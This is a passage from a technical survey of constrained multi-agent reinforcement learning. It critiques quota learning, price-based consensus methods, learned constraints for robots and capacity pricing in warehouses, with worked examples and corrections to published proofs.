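Each device then faces an ordinary CMDP. Its best reward is

$$V_i(q_i,m_i)=\max_{\pi_i}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat r_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tc_i\Big]\le q_i,$$

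where $c_i$ counts offloaded tasks, as before. (Fox and colleagues leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ in the limit. With $\gamma=0.95$, a device that always offloads would then use 20 units instead of 1, and the quotas would not add up to an expected number of users.)

### Three nested loops

Learning takes place at three speeds.

1. In the fastest loop, quotas and prices stay fixed. Each device runs a standard learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, on its forecast reward minus a price $\lambda_i$ for every task it offloads.
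2. In the middle loop, each device estimates how often its policy offloads and adjusts $\lambda_i$ by the usual primal-dual rule.
3. In the slowest loop, the devices adjust all the quotas together.

Only the third loop needs messages. Each device has its own price, whereas a shared capacity limit had one price for all agents. Devices may exceed their quotas while they learn, which Fox and colleagues accept because the quotas are meant to improve efficiency, not to ensure safety.

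For the learner in the fastest loop, the forecast delay and the price are both fixed penalties on offloading that add up to $d(1+m_i)+\lambda_i$. DCC therefore also has the problem of ties at the right price, where a Q-learning device that keeps to one action per state may use somewhat more or less than its quota.

### How the quotas change

The slowest loop tries to maximise $F=\sum_iV_i(q_i,m_i)$. A slightly larger $q_i$ lets device $i$ offload more, which is worth $\lambda_i$ per unit to that device. It also raises the forecast of every other device. Device $j$ offloads in a share $q_j$ of steps, so it loses $q_j\,d'(1+m_j)$ per unit, where $d'$ is the slope of the penalty. Hence

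$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}=\lambda_i-\sum_{j\ne i}q_j\,d'(1+m_j).$$

Changing the quotas also changes the devices' policies, but this can be ignored for small changes. The policies are already the best for the current quotas, so adjusting them slightly makes no first-order difference, a result economists call the envelope theorem.

If a device's best quota lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero there, so the device's private price for quota equals the congestion that its use causes for the others. This price plus the device's own delay equals the total delay that one more task causes. Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax.

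Suppose 20 devices have the gains from the first server example, which are 6 for a lone user and 1 less for each further user. At equal quotas of 0.1, a device using the server shares it with 1.9 others on average. Each extra unit of quota therefore adds $6-1.9=4.1$ to its own expected gain and reduces the others' combined gain by 1.9. The quotas should rise until these two amounts are equal. This happens at $3/19$, about 0.16, where both are 3 and the expected total gain is 9.5 per step.

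The same formula shrinks the quota of a device that leaves part of it unused. The unused part has a price of zero but still adds to every other device's forecast, so the derivative is negative.

Devices do not know their exact prices while learning, so each estimates the derivative by solving its own problem three times: with the current $q_i$ and $m_i$, with a slightly larger $q_i$, and with a slightly larger $m_i$. Other devices affect device $i$ only through the sum $m_i$, so the third solution gives the effect of any of them. Changing the 20 quotas one at a time would instead take 21 evaluations per device.

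For each quota update, each device must report how much it loses when $m_i$ rises, and then its new quota. A coordinator returns the two totals, and each device subtracts its own part. With 20 devices, this takes 42 numbers per update, however long the devices learn between updates. If the penalty is linear with a known slope, the devices need only the total quota, which takes 21 numbers. Fox and colleagues do not model this exchange, but they suggest that the server could broadcast the values or the devices could agree on them by consensus.

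Training is the greater burden, because each evaluation requires learning a policy. The estimates are also sensitive to noise. With a test step of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in one evaluation shifts the estimated slope by 0.2. Using the learned $\lambda_i$ in the formula would avoid both problems and reduce the evaluations per update from three to one. Fox and colleagues propose this but have checked it only in small systems where they could compute $\lambda_i$ exactly.

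### When the forecast is right

Fox and colleagues state that the forecast equals the true reward if the penalty is linear, for any joint policy in which the devices offload as often as their quotas allow. This holds only if the devices act independently. Suppose two devices each offload half the time and $d(n)=n-1$. If they act independently, like the devices with separate coins, they offload together in a quarter of steps and the average total delay is ½, as forecast. The delay is zero if they take turns and 1 if they always offload together. The proof goes wrong where it replaces the number of other devices offloading *when device $i$ offloads* with their overall average.

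DCC can therefore find the best plan for independent devices when the penalty is linear and somebody knows the right quotas. A central controller, or devices that share a clock or seed, might do better by avoiding collisions.

Each device's chance of offloading also has to be the same at every step, so independent choices alone are not quite enough. In the simulated environment, offloading makes a device's data fresh again and uses no energy. If twenty devices start with fresh data and each offloads whenever its data reaches an age of five steps, they all offload together at every fifth step. Each device then encounters 19 other users when it had forecast 3.8.

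An experiment with language models shows that results can depend on how many agents use a resource at once, even when average use barely changes. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents completed up to eight jobs, depending on how they spread their requests. With one model, Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents sent almost the same share of requests to the resource labelled A in both cases, 160 and 158 out of 216. Different numbers mainly stopped agents in the same group from making the same choice. Different numbers made no difference with another model, Haiku, which chose A every time.

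If the penalty is curved, the forecast is wrong even for independent devices. For an offloading device, Fox and colleagues bound the error by

$$\frac{m_i}{N-1}\,d(N)-d(1+m_i).$$

The table applies this to 20 independent devices that each offload 10% of the time.

| Penalty $d(n)$ | True average penalty per offload | Forecast | Size of error | Bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n-1}$ | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 | −0.94 |
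| $n-1$ | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| $(n-1)^2$ | 5.32 | 3.61 | 1.71 | 32.49 |

For the squared penalty, the bound is 19 times the actual error. Its first term is the average penalty if the other 19 devices either all offload or all stay away, which is the worst case for a convex penalty. The average is far lower when devices act independently. For the square-root penalty, the printed bound is negative, so no error size can satisfy it. The inequality in the proof reverses for concave penalties, and taking the absolute value of the expression corrects the bound.

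The error also affects which quotas look best. If offloading to an idle server again gains 6 and the penalty is squared, the best equal quotas according to the forecast are 0.074, with a predicted total gain of 5.95 per step. Independent devices actually gain 4.01 with these quotas, and would gain 4.35 with the best equal quotas, which are 0.060. Devices that rely on the forecast therefore overuse the server, though far less than independent learners do.

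### Why the search may stop too early

The convergence theorem guarantees only a locally best set of quotas. With a linear penalty and two devices, the forecast total delay is $2q_1q_2$. This is zero if either device has the whole quota, but ½ if each has a quota of ½. A convex function cannot be higher midway between two points than at both of them, so the congestion term is not convex in the quotas.

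This happens because a device never delays itself. In the example with a linear penalty, moving 0.1 of quota from one of the 20 devices to another leaves total use unchanged but raises the total gain by 0.02. The equal quotas of $3/19$ are therefore a saddle point, where the derivatives are zero but unequal changes improve the result. If three devices can always offload and the others never can, the total gain is 12 instead of 9.5. Identical devices that start with equal quotas and follow the exact derivatives never reach this division. Random errors in the estimates would eventually push them away from the saddle point.

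Real devices each need fresh data, so the first few tasks a device offloads are usually worth more than later ones, which favours equal quotas. With a linear penalty of slope 1, such transfers do not improve on an equal division if each device's marginal value of quota, before accounting for congestion, falls by more than 2 per unit. It is unknown whether this was true in the experiments. Planning for teams like Becker and colleagues' rovers is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best division for every kind of coupling.

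A smaller gap in the theorem is that the best quota often lies exactly where $V_i$ has no derivative. Fox and colleagues show only that a derivative exists for almost all quotas. Suppose five devices have an urgent task worth 6 in half of all steps and a routine one worth 2 otherwise, with a linear penalty. The best equal quota is ½, which covers exactly the urgent tasks. At ½, the marginal value of quota to a device drops from 4 to 0, so it never equals the marginal harm to the others, which is 2. Quotas that move in ever smaller steps would probably still settle close to ½, so the gap matters more for the proof than in practice.

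The theorem also requires the random test steps $\varepsilon$ used to estimate the derivatives to have a finite average of $1/\varepsilon^2$, because very small steps magnify noise. Steps of a fixed size and random sign meet this condition, but normally distributed steps do not.

### What the experiments show

Fox and colleagues call their simulations a proof of concept in toy environments. The age of a device's data is capped at 15 steps, and its battery holds up to 15 units of energy. At each step, the device receives a penalty equal to the age of its data plus any energy shortfall. Processing locally uses a random amount of energy, and a device whose battery runs out has to pause and recharge. The results are averages over 15 randomly generated environments.

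DCC used Q-learning, started with quotas of zero and updated them five times. Every method had the same number of learning steps, about 1.6 million. That total would be consistent with 16 evaluations of 100,000 steps, three for each quota update and one at the end. If so, DCC used most of its steps to estimate slopes.

DCC did better than independent Q-learning at every system size. In the larger systems, independent Q-learning did worse than never offloading. MAPPO, which trains with a central critic, was competitive in small systems but quickly fell behind as the number of devices grew. With ten devices, it was still overusing the server when training ended.

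More training helped MAPPO. According to the main text, after ten million steps it performed about as well as DCC when there were ten devices, but according to the appendix, DCC stayed ahead at every size. Either way, DCC learned from much less experience, partly because it knew the penalty function, which the other methods had to learn from the delays they encountered.

The appendix adds two baselines. Giving independent learners the group's total reward helped little. A single central learner did reasonably well with ten devices, but with 20 its cost was about 15 times that of never offloading. It was a weak baseline because it used standard settings and had to learn which actions were impossible by being penalised for them. The comparisons include neither the joint optimum nor simpler schemes such as fixed equal quotas or one shared price, so they do not show how much of the possible gain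 DCC achieves.

Starting from quotas close to the final ones improved early results but made little difference after five updates. In another test, with 20 devices and a penalty of $(n-1)^\alpha$, all methods offloaded less as $\alpha$ rose, most clearly DCC and MAPPO. With ten devices the exponent made almost no difference, probably because three devices rarely used the server at the same time, and with two the penalty is 1 whatever the exponent.

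Fox and colleagues also checked the theory against exact solutions from linear programs. In 15 small random environments for each exponent, a device's own slope matched its price, and the slope for the other devices' use matched the formula. With ten devices, the forecast was exact for linear penalties. For the other penalties, the text reports that errors were always below the bound, but a caption says "in most cases".

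Many offloading systems instead put the group's cost directly into each device's reward. In *Coordinated Offloading* (Rafid, Famitafreshi and colleagues, 2026), each device chooses what fraction of a task to send and to which of five servers. Training is centralised and execution decentralised. If a device meets its deadlines and energy limits, its reward is $1/\bar c_i+\lambda_{\text{team}}/\bar c$, where $\bar c_i$ is its own average cost and $\bar c$ the average over all devices. The method had a lower total cost than several standard learners. But this reward gives other devices little weight, whereas the DCC condition counts the harm to them in full. With 15 devices, equal costs and $\lambda_{\text{team}}=1$, a device gives a small increase in another's cost one sixteenth of the weight it gives to the same increase in its own.

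### Limits that change at every step

DCC limits average behaviour, which helps little when robots meet in a narrow corridor and must immediately decide who gives way. *ReCoDe* (Amir, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with robots that already have a hand-designed controller. At every step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the velocity that best serves the robot's goal without risking a collision. Such controllers are safe but often leave robots deadlocked, each waiting for another to move.

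ReCoDe keeps the controller's objective $J$ and its safe set $\mathcal{U}$ and adds one learned constraint:

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(o,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u-a\|\le b.$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes and $u$ is its velocity. A neural network uses the robot's observations and messages from its neighbours to suggest a velocity $a$ and set a radius $b$, which limits how far the controller may depart from $a$. Suppose the controller would otherwise drive forward at 1 metre per second. With $a=0$ and $b=0.2$, the robot slows to 0.2 metres per second and lets another pass, while with $b=1.5$ it continues at 1 metre per second. If no safe velocity satisfies the learned constraint, the robot may break that constraint but not the safety limits.

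Amir and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of constraints can keep a robot as close as desired to any path that stays strictly within the safety limits. This establishes that good constraints exist, but training still has to find them. A second result explains when a larger radius helps. Suppose the learned estimate of an action's value is nearly flat around $a$, while the controller's objective clearly favours some direction. If the right weighted combination of the two is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $Q^*$, the chosen velocity satisfies

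$$Q^*(o,u)\ge Q^*(o,a)+b\Delta-2\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more decisive the controller's objective is than the learned estimate. The weights are unknown in practice, so the network has to learn when to rely on the controller.

Amir and colleagues trained the network in simulation with MAPPO and tested it on four tasks: two teams swapping places in a corridor, a team passing obstacles without losing radio contact, large robots reaching separate goals in a small room, and sensors coordinating their positions. The table shows the average reward per step.

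| Task | ReCoDe | Original controller | Best other method | Learning without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor swap | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −4.50 |
| Staying connected | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | −3.85 |
| Separate goals | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Sensor placement | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

ReCoDe needed about 5% as much experience as learning without a controller. In the corridor task, it did better than two other versions, one that learned the controller's goal position and one that learned both that position and the constraint. The expert's objective evidently contained knowledge that was hard to replace through learning. The trained network also worked on six real robots in a corridor 90 centimetres wide. The robots, which could exchange messages within 1.5 metres, swapped places consistently, while the original controller deadlocked in every trial.

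The proposed explanation, that robots follow the learned suggestion in crowds and the controller elsewhere, has less support. The radius did shrink with more neighbours and grow near the goal, but the correlations were only −0.03 and 0.08, and even the larger accounts for less than 1% of the radius's variation.

ReCoDe and DCC both let an agent optimise within a limit on its own behaviour, but their limits depend on different information. A ReCoDe robot needs fresh messages from its neighbours at every step. Its limits come from training on the reward, and no formula relates them to the harm the robot does to others. The method assumes a convex optimisation problem at each step, and Amir and colleagues have tested it only on tasks that involve navigation.

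### Planning with neighbours

*Model predictive control* (MPC) means planning a few steps ahead with a model and then replanning, as one of the restless-bandit policies did. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributed MPC as a Function Approximator* (Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the neural network with the planning problem. The problem's solution gives the agents' actions, and its optimal value is the estimate $Q(s,a)$ of future cost. Each agent has private, adjustable parameters $\theta_i$ that describe its model, costs and safety margins.

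Each agent's state affects its neighbours' next states. The agents solve the planning problem together using the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which repeats three steps.

1. Each agent plans its own path and a version of its neighbours' paths, with a penalty for departing from the versions last agreed.
2. Neighbours exchange these versions and average them.
3. Each agent adjusts its multipliers, which act as prices on the remaining disagreement.

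The agents then use consensus to add up their local costs, so that all of them know the value of the joint plan.

Q-learning requires the derivative of this value with respect to each parameter. The envelope theorem, which also gave the quota derivative in DCC, shows that this equals the derivative of the Lagrangian at the optimal plan and Lagrange multipliers. The Lagrangian is a sum with one term per agent, and each term contains only that agent's parameters. If ADMM and the consensus rounds run until they converge, the local updates together equal the update a central learner would make, so no agent has to adapt to a target that shifts because the others are learning.

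This requires every agent to recover the right shadow prices for its own constraints. Mallick and colleagues prove that each agent does so if the costs are strictly convex, but they assume that strict convexity makes the optimal prices unique. It guarantees only that the optimal plan is unique. For example, if two constraints impose the same limit, the price of that limit can be divided between them in many ways. The result needs a further condition that excludes such redundancy.

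The method exchanges far more data than DCC. In the first test, three agents in a row planned ten steps ahead. Each agent's state had two numbers, so a path, including its starting point, contained 22. In each round of ADMM, every agent sends two paths to each neighbour, for a total of 176 numbers across the row. With 50 rounds of ADMM and 100 of consensus, the agents send about 9,200 numbers per evaluation, and learning can need two evaluations per step. After training, the agents no longer need the consensus rounds and can use fewer rounds of ADMM, but they still have to exchange plans before every action. Mallick and colleagues consider the approach less suitable where communication is burdensome.

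In that test, the agents learned almost as fast as a central learner. They started with an inaccurate model but eventually outperformed a controller that planned for 25 possible models at once. The second test was a simulated power network with four areas, one of which could not generate enough electricity for itself. A neighbouring area learned to send it a larger surge of power in time. The learned policy broke no limits in 100 episodes and had lower costs than two conventional controllers that knew the true model. Both tests involve linear systems with convex costs, for which the method is designed. Mallick and colleagues leave open how errors build up when the agents stop the rounds early.

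### Language-model agents with a common budget

Agents built on language models increasingly share resources without explicit quotas. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate. Some of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also did worse than the coordinator when booking urgent clinic appointments, placing group orders and merging code before a deadline.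 In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. In the code-merging task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew the order of priority. Like a price, a common ranking lets each agent compare its own job with jobs it knows little about.

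## Agreeing on a price while the system runs, 2024 to 2026

The devices in DCC have to relearn their policies whenever their quotas change. Agents can avoid this by learning in advance how to behave at every price. After deployment, only the price has to change, and it can follow the load from one step to the next.

### A policy that takes the price as an input

Suppose a device has a quota of 0.4 and, as in the earlier example, its tasks are equally likely to be urgent, worth 6, or routine, worth 2. If it always takes the same action in a given state, no fixed price makes it use exactly 0.4, because its use drops from 0.5 to 0 at a price of 6. Changing the price during training does not help if the device keeps only its final policy, because that policy suits the price at the end of training.

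Calvo-Fullana and co-authors proposed a remedy in 2024, which they called *state augmentation*. The price becomes part of what the agent observes, so the device learns a single policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that responds well to any price in a given range. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the price keeps moving by the usual rule, applied to the device's actual use $u_k$ at step $k$:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha(u_k-q)\}.$$

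Just below 6, the device uses 0.5 on average, so the price rises by an average of $0.1\alpha$ per step. Above 6, it uses nothing and the price falls by $0.4\alpha$ per step. The price is therefore below 6 about four fifths of the time, and average use is 0.4. Switching between policies, which spoils the end of ordinary training, here lets the device earn 2.4 per step, the most that any policy could earn within the quota.

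The price also keeps a record of past overuse. The update never lowers the price by more than $\alpha(q-u_k)$, so adding up $K$ steps gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}u_k-q\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\alpha K}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and a price that climbs from 0 to 6, average use exceeds the quota by at most 0.2 after 3,000 steps and 0.02 after 30,000. A badly trained policy earns less reward but still meets this bound, provided that high prices make the device use less than its quota, which keeps the price from rising forever. The argument fails if the designer caps the price and the price reaches the cap, because further overuse then no longer raises it.

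### Averaging prices between neighbours

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends this to a group of agents with separable dynamics, additive rewards and a limit $C$ on average total use. A single price splits this problem exactly into one problem per agent, but no agent can observe total use, and each can communicate only with its neighbours. Each agent therefore keeps its own copy $\lambda_i$ of the price.

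Each agent learns a price-dependent policy without exchanging messages during training, and agents of the same type can share one policy. Training does not use the limit $C$, so changing it does not require new policies. In operation, each agent repeats three steps.

1. It acts on its own state and its own copy of the price.
2. It compares its use with an equal share of the limit: $\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_i+\alpha(u_i-C/N)\}$.
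3. It tells its neighbours the result and moves towards the average $\bar\lambda_i$ of theirs: $\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\epsilon(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda_i)$.

The third step is a consensus step like the one that earlier methods applied to value estimates, but here each message is a single number. It also lets an agent use more than its equal share. If two agents have a joint limit of 8 units and use 6 and 2, the first raises its price by $2\alpha$ and the second lowers its price by the same amount. Averaging cancels the two changes, so the first agent can keep using 6. Without the third step, each agent would limit itself to 4 units.

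The cancellation is exact only if all agents have the same number of neighbours. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues show that the copies converge to an average that weights each agent by its number of neighbours. For example, if three agents in a row have a limit of 10.5, each agent's share is 3.5. If the outer two use 5 units each and the middle one uses 2, total use is 12. But the middle agent has two neighbours and counts twice, so the weighted average is $(5+2+2+5)/4=3.5$, and the common price stops rising while the group is 1.5 units over its limit. The rule from the earlier averaging example, in which linked agents gave each other's numbers a weight of one third, would avoid this.

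### How far the copies can drift apart

The second step keeps pulling the copies apart, because the agents use different amounts, and the third pulls them together. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which the most persistent disagreement shrinks in one round of averaging, $\ell$ the number of rounds per step, and $\sigma$ a bound on how far the agents' use differs from the average. In the long run, the distance between the copies and their average is at most

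$$\delta=\frac{\rho^{\ell}}{1-\rho^{\ell}}\,\alpha\sigma.$$

The proof treats the averaging as symmetric. If some agents have more neighbours than others, the bound needs an extra factor of at most the square root of the ratio of the largest number of neighbours to the smallest.

Two more assumptions turn disagreement about the price into a bound on total use. An agent's average use must change by at most $L$ per unit of price, and the learned policies must come within $e$ of the best ones, in both reward and use, at every price. If the average price also settles at the value a central coordinator would choose, and that value respects the limit, then

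$$\text{average total use}\;\le\;C+L\sqrt N\,\delta+Ne.$$

The middle term shrinks with more rounds of averaging, better connections or a smaller $\alpha$. The step size $\epsilon$ matters as much, and increasing it requires no extra messages. The table lists values for one round per step and $\alpha=0.01$. The tests used $\epsilon=0.01$, which moves each copy only 1% of the way towards its neighbours' average.

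| Network | Steps to halve a disagreement, $\epsilon=0.01$ | Bound $\delta$ | Steps to halve a disagreement, $\epsilon=0.5$ | Bound $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agents, all linked | 59 | $0.85\sigma$ | under 1 | $0.007\sigma$ |
| 7 agents in a row | 517 | $7.5\sigma$ | 10 | $0.14\sigma$ |
| 1,000 agents in a row | 14 million | $200{,}000\sigma$ | 280,000 | $4{,}000\sigma$ |

The assumption of a gradual response is also a problem. At a price of 6, the best policy for urgent and routine tasks jumps from using 0.5 to using nothing, so no finite $L$ exists. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge such jumps for exact policies and point out that a neural network responds smoothly. However, a smooth response must differ from the best policy's by at least 0.25 somewhere near a price of 6. For ten devices, the term $Ne$ is therefore at least 2.5 tasks, compared with a limit of four.

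The record-keeping argument avoids this difficulty. Averaging leaves the weighted average of the agents' copies of the price unchanged. So if all agents have the same number of neighbours and the price starts at zero, then after $K$ steps average total use exceeds the limit by at most $N\bar\lambda_K/(\alpha K)$, where $\bar\lambda_K$ is the average copy. This bound does not require smooth responses or accurate policies, although they still matter for the reward.

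### Seven buildings and one grid

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of buildings with solar panels and batteries, using recorded data on electricity prices, demand and sunshine. Each building is controlled by an agent, which decides every hour how much energy to take from the grid and from the battery, and can postpone some of the building's demand. The main test had seven buildings in two loosely connected groups, each with one building that needed twice as much energy as the others. The agents had to minimise energy bills while keeping the buildings' average total grid use below 27% of peak demand, or 47.14 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour.

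A building could satisfy that limit by postponing demand forever, so each one also had to meet all its demand in the long run. Each building enforced this with a second price, a penalty on unmet demand, which it did not share. The theorems do not cover this second price.

Two policies, one per type of building, took less than half an hour to train. The benchmark used the same policies, but a central coordinator, or oracle, saw every building's use at every step and set one price. Both arrangements met the limit in all ten runs of 3,000 hours, but the energy bill was 0.086% higher when the buildings agreed on prices with their neighbours. That difference measures the effect of communicating only locally, and does not show how close either arrangement came to the lowest possible bill.

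The formal bound explains little of this success. If grid use is proportional to demand, the ordinary buildings averaged about 5 kWh and the two large ones about 10, so $\sigma$ is about 6. Even with every building linked to every other, the copies could then differ from their average by 5. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues estimate that each unit of disagreement could add 22.3 kWh to total use, so the violation could exceed 110 kWh. By contrast, if the buildings had equally many neighbours and the price ended near its reported value of 1.49, the excess would be at most $7\times1.49/(0.01\times3000)$, or about 0.35 kWh, by the record-keeping argument.

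### What switching off the messages tests

Without consensus, the same policies kept grid use below the limit, but the two large buildings postponed more and more demand. Their prices rose to the ceiling of 15 and stayed there. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that consensus is necessary for a feasible solution.

The comparison, however, was with a system of fixed equal quotas, in which each building enforced a seventh of the limit, or 6.7 kWh, on its own. That is more than an ordinary building needs but much less than the 10 kWh a large one needs. Raising the limit would help the large buildings only once a seventh of it reached 10 kWh, at about 40% of peak demand. This fits the other tests without consensus, where unmet demand still grew at limits of 30% and 40%.

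Quotas proportional to demand would have given each ordinary building about 5.2 kWh and each large one about 10.5 kWh, enough for both kinds. The buildings could have received these numbers once and then run without messages. The experiment shows that equal quotas fail for unequal buildings, but not how much consensus improves on sensible quotas, such as those that DCC tries to learn. An adjustable price should have a clearer advantage when demand shifts unpredictably between buildings.

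Regular contact matters for the same reason. A large building that lost contact for a day would raise its price by about 0.8, because it would again try to meet an equal share.

In another test, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues fixed both prices and trained 414 separate policies, one for each combination of a grid price and a penalty on unmet demand. Only seven combinations respected the grid limit without letting postponed demand grow, which shows how hard it is to find a workable pair of fixed prices. But these policies differed from the price-dependent policy in two ways, because their prices stayed fixed and they did not take prices as inputs. Testing the price-dependent policy at fixed prices would separate the two effects.

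They also trained four standard multi-agent methods with one of the seven combinations, a price of 8 and a penalty of 8. Two of the methods, including MAPPO, stayed near the grid limit and had energy bills close to those of the buildings with adjustable prices. The other two exceeded the limit.

Finally, the same two policies ran on groups of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the buildings' prices converged to a common value. However, the comparison with the oracle covers only seven buildings. The table also shows that a long, sparse network of 1,000 buildings would reach agreement far more slowly than a dense one.

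### Why unused capacity still had a price

The buildings used an average of 44.89 kWh of the 47.14 available. At an optimum, a limit has a price of zero if total use stays below it, but the reported price was 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with the oracle.

The buildings' average grid use probably could not change much, because a building that must eventually meet all its demand can shift its grid use to another hour, but its average use is still roughly its demand minus what its battery supplies. The seven buildings needed about 25.7% of peak demand on average, so a limit of 27% left some capacity unused and a limit of 20% could not be met. This matches the test at 20%, where unmet demand grew steadily.

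The unused capacity, 0.32 kWh per building in the oracle's update, should have lowered the price by an average of 0.0032 per step, or nearly 10 over 3,000 steps. Since the price started at zero, it could stay positive on average only if the floor at zero stopped it from falling further in some hours. Most likely, the price rose in busy periods and returned to zero in quiet ones, and 1.49 and 2.11 are averages over time. With a constant step size, the price responds to recent use and never settles at its long-run value.

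Such a price may even be useful, because it encourages buildings to move demand out of busy periods. For a real grid, that matters more than limiting average use over four months, because such a limit still allows very high peaks. But the results do not include peak use, so they do not show whether the price reduced it.

The weights could plausibly explain the difference between 1.49 and 2.11. The oracle responds to the plain average of the buildings' use, while consensus responds to an average weighted by each building's number of neighbours. If the two large buildings had relatively few neighbours, their use would count for less and the price would rise less. The constant step size alone is a weaker explanation, because the oracle used the same one.

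Amaya-Corredor and colleagues attribute the nearly identical behaviour at different prices to the policies' low sensitivity to moderate price changes. The second price, the penalty for unmet demand, may also matter, because the incentive to take one more unit from the grid is that penalty minus the grid price and the cost of electricity. If the grid price and the penalty both rise by 0.62, the incentive stays the same. Similarly, in the seven workable combinations of fixed prices, higher grid prices mostly went with higher penalties.

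### Predicting the response to a price

A price that reacts to overuse works best when agents can respond quickly. In a warehouse network, goods ordered this week may arrive many weeks later, so a price that rises only when deliveries exceed capacity comes too late. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, instead uses a planner to predict how agents will respond. Each agent is a fixed policy that orders one product and takes a price on delivery capacity as an input. The planner broadcasts a price for each week, and each week has its own limit on expected deliveries.

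The planner does not know beforehand how much capacity to buy, so it has to compare many plans. Simulating every product for each plan would take too long. Wang and colleagues therefore train two neural networks on simulated data. One predicts total deliveries from a list of prices and can also help the planner search for suitable prices. The other takes a capacity plan and directly gives the prices that should keep deliveries within it. Both look 26 weeks ahead.

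The response to a price depends on the mix of products ordered as well as on the total. Suppose two groups each order 1,000 crates, and a price of 1 cuts orders for some products by 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the affected products make up half of the first group's orders and nine tenths of the second's, the first total falls to 900 and the second to 820. A model given only the original totals would predict the same response for both groups.

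To capture the mix, the networks summarise each product's recent history, combine these summaries within ten classes of demand, and add each class's share of products and of total demand. Training also varies the mix deliberately. In simulation, this reduced the forecast error by 16–19% compared with models that ignored the mix. The next table shows the average amount by which deliveries exceeded capacity, as a percentage of capacity. Near-limit weeks are those in which deliveries would use more than 90% of capacity if there were no price.

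| How the planner sets prices | Usual mix, all weeks | Usual mix, near-limit weeks | High-demand mix, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from totals | 2.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Directly, from the mix | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| By search, with separate product forecasts | 8.6 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| By search, with forecasts from the mix | 4.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

Wang and colleagues report 20–51% fewer violations when the mix changes, but both percentages match the first column, which is for the usual mix. With the high-demand mix, the reductions are 50% and 68%. Even the best method exceeded capacity by more than 10% in about one near-limit week in ten with the usual mix, and one in four with the high-demand mix.

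A planner could avoid nearly all violations by setting very high prices. Training discourages this with a small penalty on the prices, but the results include neither profits nor unused capacity, so they do not show which method makes the best use of a warehouse.

The planner also needs information from only a fraction of the products. In simulation, samples of about 20,000 worked almost as well as data on all 500,000. To forecast deliveries, the planner scales up the sample's predicted deliveries using an estimate of total demand. Prices need no scaling because they are the same for every product. This suits a system that can easily broadcast to its agents but can't easily collect data from all of them.

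The evidence from actual operations is narrower. Wang and colleagues trained forecasting models only on simulated data and compared their predictions with past deliveries at a major retailer. In a period with a delivery target 20% below normal, the average error was 11.1% for the model that used the mix, 13.3% for separate product forecasts and 18.1% for the model based on totals. In an unconstrained period, the errors were 15.2%, 16.4% and 22.8%, respectively. Correcting the first model with early observations from the same periods reduced its error to 6.9% in the constrained period and 9.8% in the unconstrained one.

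Simulated data may have been more relevant than older real data because the simulator ran the current ordering policies. In one comparison, a model trained on records from earlier policies had an error of 25.6% when predicting a week ahead, compared with 12.7% for the same type of model trained in simulation.

These comparisons test predictions of what happened at the prices in force, not whether other prices would have changed deliveries as predicted. The network that sets prices has been tested only in simulation, and all the figures on violations and samples also come from simulation.

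### Prices when agents interact in pairs

A price on total use does not determine which of two robots should give way. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a price to a *coordination graph*, which divides the team's value into terms for small groups of agents. The dynamics are still separable, but rewards and costs may depend on pairs of agents. Zhang and Lesser's work on sensors also used the idea of a coordination graph, but without limits on costs.

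For every pair $R$, the method estimates two values of the pair's joint action: the future reward $Q^{\text{reward}}_R$ and the future constraint score $Q^{\text{cost}}_R$, which is negative when collisions are likely. All pairs share one neural network, however large the team is. To act, the agents look for the joint action that maximises

$$\sum_R\big(Q^{\text{reward}}_R+\lambda\,Q^{\text{cost}}_R\big),$$

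using the same kind of messages as the sensors. Suppose one action has a reward value of 10 and a constraint score of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The first is better at prices below 0.25 and the second at prices above it. Because the price enters only at this point, a user can change the balance between reward and safety without retraining.

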